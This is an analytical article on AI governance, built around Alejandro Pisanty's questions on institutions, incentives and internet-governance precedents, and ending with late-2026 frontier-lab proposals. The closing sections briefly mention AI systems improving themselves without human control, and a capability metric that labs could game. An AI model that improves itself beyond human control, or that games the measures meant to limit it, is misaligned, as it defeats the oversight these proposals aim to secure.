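In his third question, Pisanty asks what people want from governance, because the answer determines what kind of institution they need. His examples were more competition, less discrimination and bias, more respect for intellectual property, and wider access to resources for the Global South. A competition authority could promote competition, and courts and equality bodies could work to reduce discrimination and bias. Copyright law already deals with much of the concern about intellectual property.

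Access for the Global South doesn't fit this pattern. A sectoral regulator in a rich country has no duty to share computing power or research funds with poorer countries, so that goal needs agreements between states or an institution with money to spend. The goal also closely resembles the third of Gurumurthy's rights. So one goal on Pisanty's own list gives some support to a larger international role.

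Safety was not among his examples, though he left the list open. Cerf, who spoke next, put the risk to users first and said that providers of high-risk services, such as medical diagnosis or financial advice, should have to show that they had taken widely agreed steps to reduce it. William Drake, a scholar of internet governance, observed in the same session that the international discussion had recently focused mainly on safety, then shifted to innovation and investment. If goals change that quickly, an institution designed around one of them may soon be out of date. This is a reason to prefer bodies that are easy to reform, but it doesn't settle whether they should be national or international.

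### A federated approach or an international organisation

In Riyadh Pisanty concluded that governance should avoid "the delusion of a one world government". He saw no need for either a UN agency for AI or the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that UN members had adopted that September. He preferred "federated", or distributed, governance and cited the United Kingdom's practice of regulating sector by sector.

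The British example supports him only partly. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to apply common principles to AI. But in 2023 it also created a central institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test the most advanced models, a job that did not belong to any sector.

The compact led to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which is anything like a world government. The dialogue's official purpose, as quoted by Pielemeier and colleagues, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". A better objection to such a forum is Pisanty's old doubt about the IGF, that there was already enough discussion.

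Others share his preference for many bodies. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding the existing network of AI governance bodies rather than consolidating it. It also calls for wider access to the bodies that write AI standards, especially for low- and middle-income countries, so that the standards suit different needs and have more legitimacy.

Yik Chan Chin, a professor in Beijing who works with the IGF's policy network on AI, wanted more coordination than this. In Riyadh she doubted that the freedom to innovate without permission, which served the early internet, suited complex systems that act with some autonomy. She wanted ways to make different rules compatible without requiring them to be identical, and named three subjects to address globally: how to classify and evaluate risks, who is liable, and what data goes into training. She argued that existing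 international bodies coordinate poorly, so some global institution should connect national, regional and international efforts. In 2025 she asked people to give the UN's panel and dialogue a chance.

Her proposal is closer to Pisanty's than the dispute over a UN agency suggests. An institution that connects other bodies without commanding them is compatible with distributed governance. It could also settle who coordinates when several bodies share a problem, which his three steps leave open. Muñoz also mentioned the UN, but neither record of her remarks makes clear whether she wanted it to lead. Her sentence is unintelligible in the official transcript, IGF's *DC-CIV & DC-NN From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (2024), and ambiguous in Digital Watch's.

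Surasky, Sanabria and Perotti examine the case for a full international organisation for AI in *Una organización para la inteligencia artificial* (2026). They compare how the ITU, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency began, combined political authority with technical skill, involved non-state actors and supervised compliance. They argue that AI combines several difficulties: private companies hold much of the capability, computing power is unevenly spread, the risks cut across fields, and nobody knows how the technology will develop. They conclude that an organisation for AI is plausible only if it is gradual, modular and dependent on political conditions.

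A modular organisation could fit Pisanty's method, since each module could address a separate problem. The three precedents began with different problems. Telecommunications networks had to be compatible, aircraft that crossed borders needed common safety rules, and governments wanted inspectors to check that others were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The question for AI is whether any of its problems requires the same rule or inspection everywhere.

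States had a strong incentive to cooperate on telecommunications because their networks had to connect without interfering with one another, but Drake could not yet see which parts of AI, if any, absolutely required such coordination. He also doubted that UN members could soon negotiate the binding commitments on AI that China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, were demanding. Binding agreements are possible outside the UN. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024.

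The strongest candidate for inspection would be an AI system so dangerous that careless development in one country could harm people in all the others. National regulators acting separately could not deal with that problem. Pisanty is not known to have set out a view on extreme risks of this kind, or on any particular AI treaty. The closest he came in Riyadh was saying that governance should address risks "present in reality, and not only the imaginary ones", but he did not say which risks he considered imaginary. His rejection of a UN agency depends on that judgement, and his own method would require him to examine the problem before ruling out the agency.

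### Digital agency and Mexico's AI bills

Pisanty also objects to AI laws because governments may neglect research and computing while they write them. In Riyadh he recommended replacing "digital sovereignty" with "digital agency", an idea he credited to a paper by Akash Kapur (spelled "Kapoor" in the transcript). In his view, a country seeking sovereignty closes its borders and adopts many rules that are based on fear and largely copied from the countries that developed the technology. A country with agency tries to become capable, even if it gives up some sovereignty by collaborating with other countries and universities. He said legislators who regulate AI without putting substantial money into research and computing "are lying to you", because they condemn their country to importing the technology in ways it cannot control. He praised Denmark, Japan and Italy for building major computing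 facilities.

The advice to invest is sound for a country that wants researchers able to examine AI systems as well as build them. But his examples do not show that general laws hinder such investment. Denmark and Italy are EU members subject to the AI Act, and Italy passed its own AI law in 2025. Japan passed one the same year, aimed mainly at promoting research and use. Investment also does little for someone to whom an automated system has wrongly refused a benefit, the kind of case that concerns Muñoz. She was among the Mexican experts who set out an alternative in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for an AI policy centred on human rights.

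Mexico's Senate has since received proposals for a general AI law. Ruiz Ruiz, a senator from the governing Morena party, made one in February 2026, in *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. El Cronista's *Adios inteligencia artificial quieren restringir el uso en los celulares* describes a Senate proposal, prepared over ten months of consultation with experts, that sorts offences into minor, serious and very serious. The proposal targets sexual deepfakes made without consent, and would ban both using AI to manipulate elections and operating autonomous systems that could seriously harm people. Pisanty is not known to have commented on either text.

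His second question would probably divide these prohibitions by whether existing law offers a starting point. Mexico already punishes people who share intimate images without consent, under reforms known as the Ley Olimpia, although El Cronista presents the practices as operating in a legal vacuum. Legislators could extend that offence to fakes where it does not yet cover them. Electoral law is a similar starting point for manipulation. The ban on dangerous autonomous systems has no such obvious starting point, and it comes closest to the problem that the 2026 incidents exposed.

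## Why AI companies would accept limits, and what the internet case can show

In June 2025, Pisanty called the last of his four questions the most important: who are the stakeholders, and why would they take part? For chatbots, he said, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral would have to agree to limit themselves, as would Chinese providers, which work under quite different rules. They would have to hold talks with their own users and clients, some of whom might become competitors. Somebody would also have to persuade the companies, as Digital Watch records, "to put some money into the operation of the system".

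### Two incentives from the internet

Pisanty answered with the example of the Domain Name System, where he said companies finally agreed to work with civil society and the technical community in ICANN because they feared the US government would impose strong competition rules. He said the fight against phishing and scams had gone very differently, but he did not explain why. His earlier description of the Anti-Phishing Working Group suggests that no government had to threaten the banks because phishing was already costing them and their customers money.

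The explanation that companies accepted limits out of fear is Pisanty's own, and the history of the largest company involved suggests that the government had direct leverage as well as a threat. Network Solutions ran the .com registry under an agreement with the US government. It resisted ICANN's authority at first and signed contracts with it only in November 1999, under pressure from the Department of Commerce. The government could press the company because its business depended on that agreement, but no AI company needs a comparable agreement to train a model.

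The phishing incentive applies to AI only where the company that causes a harm also suffers from it. Legal liability can make the company suffer from the harm, and Vinton Cerf argued in the 2025 session that it would be an important incentive for providers. He added that new protocols for communication between AI agents might show which agent was responsible for what, which gives companies a reason to design them carefully.

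Dominique Hazaël-Massieux of the W3C, which develops web standards, noted that AI companies depend on web content and services. They might all run short of both if they impoverished the sites that supply them. But a company that takes more from the web keeps all of the gain and bears only part of the damage, so a shared interest in preserving those sites probably isn't enough without a rule.

### The message of March 2026

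Pisanty returned to the subject on the mailing list of the IGF's coalition on core internet values, in a thread titled *FW* that Crépin-Leblond (2026) started. Two of his five points were familiar: people should specify which part of AI they mean, and the problems should be reasonably well defined and bounded. He also wrote that AI has no central point of control or coordination like that of the DNS, "not yet at least". And he thought it "conceivable" that a solution that includes multistakeholder governance would suit some AI problems. This is much more cautious than his claim at the WGIG reunion that such mechanisms are better at solving all internet governance problems.

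In his fifth point he turned from the internet to the general history of regulation, with tobacco and the environment as his examples. He expects large, rich and powerful companies to go through a sequence:

1. They deny the problem.
2. They deny its importance or its reach.
3. They deny their own responsibility and shift it to the people harmed.
4. They begin to fear imposed regulation, and accept the meekest form of it in advance.
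5. They weaken the regulator.
6. They capture the regulator, so that it serves the industry.

Companies take part only at the fourth stage, and only if they have strong incentives, such as fear. Pisanty warned that they also have reasons to "circle the wagons", or band together to defend themselves, and that civil society and the technical community must act decisively against this.

American tobacco law provides a clear example of the fourth stage. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and, in the same act, barred the states from requiring a stronger one. Capture is a risk at the end of the sequence, but the environmental record shows that it isn't inevitable. DuPont, the leading maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, disputed the need for controls for years, then backed international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, so the limits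 offered it a market as well as a cost. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it into a phase-out.

Pisanty added that the rich parties need incentives to pay for the institutions. He said the NetMundial meeting of 2014 and its follow-up ten years later had "totally missed" this.

Funding was unusually easy for ICANN. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society and a research scholar at Stanford, explains that each domain name has to be unique, so someone can charge for it, and ICANN receives a recurring income. AI developers don't have to enter their models in any common register, so a body for AI would need another source of money, which governments can create by law. For example, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recovers the cost of supervising online safety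 through fees on the larger services.

### Few owners and no root

In the 2025 session Luca Belli, who co-chairs the IGF's coalition on net neutrality, contrasted the internet's open and decentralised design with AI systems that very few companies can supply. Belli is talking about who owns the technology, so his contrast is compatible with Pisanty's claim that AI has no equivalent of the DNS root, a technical point that everybody has to use.

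The root gives its manager power over anyone who wants to be found on the internet. A company that breaks its contract with ICANN can lose the right to run its top-level domain. It could set up a rival root, as some people did in the 1990s, but its names would work only for users who changed their computer settings. This leverage works across borders without relying on a court in each country. It is also narrow, since a registry's contract does little to stop a fraudster who has never signed one.

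Because ownership is concentrated, a regulator has only a few companies to inspect, sue or fine, as the European Commission can now do under the AI Act. It can use this power only where the companies have assets or markets within its reach. The power also weakens as others learn to build similar systems, and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that risky capabilities would not stay within a few laboratories. Concentration also helps the companies, because a few rich firms can organise and lobby more easily than thousands of small ones.

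Mark Datysgeld, commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, described how people escape control by running AI models independently. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy, retrain and run it. He said that existing open models could already perform a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on an ordinary graphics card. Governments can still influence the supply of computing power, the main distribution platforms and their own purchasing, but he thought this influence mostly determines who can operate at scale through official channels.

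Of these, computing power is AI's closest equivalent to the root, but a chip keeps working after its maker sells it, whereas computers keep relying on the root to find names.

The leverage available to Pisanty's method therefore depends on the problem. When a danger arises inside a few large laboratories, such as an unsafe test, a government can act through the companies that own them. It has far less power over someone who misuses a published model at home. Competition and safety can also conflict. Sandrine Elmi Hersi of ARCEP, the French communications regulator, wanted a range of companies to have access to the data, computing power and energy needed to build large models. Her proposal would reduce the concentration that worries Belli but leave a safety regulator with more laboratories to watch.

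### Objections to the internet as a model

William Drake, who questioned whether AI needs international coordination, also did not expect American and Chinese companies to join an "AI engineering task force" and hum their support for voluntary standards, as IETF engineers do to gauge agreement. He thought companies had shown that they would do almost anything to promote their interests, and that multilateral regulation was impossible to contemplate under the Trump administration. Roxana Radu, another speaker, observed that the large AI companies seemed to prefer developing their own standards to negotiating them globally.

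Drake also said that the demand for governance is often unequally distributed, and later events support this. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some demand therefore now comes from inside the industry, partly from the technical community that Pisanty wanted as a counterweight to the companies. International demand also exists but is divided. WAICO, an AI organisation based in Shanghai, had 38 members by the end of August, none of them Western states (DENIC, 2026, *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026*). Chinese providers may therefore negotiate in a different forum from Western ones.

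Andrew Campling thought social media a better starting point than the internet. He described a few dominant companies that had no interest in multistakeholder initiatives unless they benefited commercially, and that could easily game such a process and draw it out until the result was irrelevant. The legal duty of care he proposed avoids this problem because a legislature can impose it whether or not the companies take part. The companies can still lobby against the law and starve or capture the regulator, so the proposal leaves the last two stages of Pisanty's sequence in place.

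Mok's first objection is that specialists in AI governance had never thought about internet governance, and that many had not even heard of ICANN. This is only an impression, and a precedent can be relevant even if specialists don't know about it. His historical argument is stronger. The internet's institutions arose under rare conditions: a research network was becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its administration, and the pioneers were there to take it on. People also wanted one internet for the whole world, whereas most users and governments would rather have more competing AI systems to choose from.

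Mok was answering Chris McElroy, who had asked CircleID's readers, among other questions, whether the lack of a root makes AI harder or easier to govern. Pisanty told the coalition that he was drafting a response to both men, but no published version is known. Sophia Bekele published a reply to Mok on CircleID, *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, which used complaints brought under ICANN's review procedure to criticise ICANN's record. Mok answered that she had misread him, since he had argued that ICANN could not be a model for AI. The lesson he does draw from ICANN is that it included civil society from the beginning.

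Pisanty agrees with much of this. He called Mok's article "a great contribution", and in his own message he shares Drake's concern about companies' interests. He also moved towards Campling's position by turning to tobacco and the environment, as Campling had looked outside internet governance for a model a year earlier. In a later message to the list, Pisanty gave his own reason for caution. Engineers built much of internet governance before many governments noticed it, so they could test their arrangements and converge on them by about 2000. AI has had no similar period of government inattention, and he finds the approaches to it more varied than those to the internet ever were. But he still wants people to work out which of the internet's lessons apply to AI, whereas Campling would not start with those lessons.

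### The proposals of late 2026

Two leading companies have since offered to accept limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

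They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that each laboratory adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

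Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, so a limit on loss would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning instead.

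Pisanty is not known to have commented on these proposals, so applying his question to them is this reference's own analysis. The question has three possible answers: fear of regulation, mutual restraint and commercial advantage.

The timing supports fear of the new Congress as an explanation for why AI companies would accept limits. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that regulation is expected to change as a result. But that fear cannot explain why Altman had already called in July, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, for a global body to guard against unsafe racing, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of his models.

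The first stages of Pisanty's sequence also fit badly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that AI companies have spent years warning that their technology could become extremely dangerous. It also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against their public message. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require.

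The fourth stage, in which companies accept the meekest regulation available, much better describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state AI laws, much as Congress overrode state rules on cigarette warnings in 1965.

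Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the text did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

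By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for more, proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require audits and place outside evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human control. These proposals go well beyond the meekest form of regulation, at least as principles.

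Mutual restraint explains the form of the November and December proposals better than fear does. A company that wants mutual restraint would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too, but it doesn't want to slow down alone. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. Kaplan says he published Anthropic's figures in response to OpenAI's, which is how companies might begin to build trust. Verification is the weak point. A company that feared cheating by its rivals should care a great deal about who checks compliance, but OpenAI's proposal leaves this open. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators addresses the question more completely.

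Competitive advantage is the motive with the least direct evidence. A limit on the most capable models seems a poor way to protect a lead, because it restrains the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. The choice of measure could still favour one company, since a limit on loss would restrict a laboratory less if its strength lay in reinforcement learning. Amodei openly relies on another kind of advantage, saying that responsible practices attract recruits and that competitors then copy those practices.

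Mutual restraint therefore best explains the offers to limit capability, while fear of stricter rules fits the October bill. A company can have several motives at once, and its statements are poor evidence of which one dominates. Its conduct would be better evidence, especially whether it kept supporting limits after the threat of legislation had passed. An agreement made only among the laboratories could also become the circle of wagons that Pisanty warned about, with civil society left outside.

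The October bill does offer one answer to his question about money, which is to let AI companies pay the evaluators who inspect them as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate, gave high ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again is also tempted to be lenient, unless someone other than the company chooses the evaluator.
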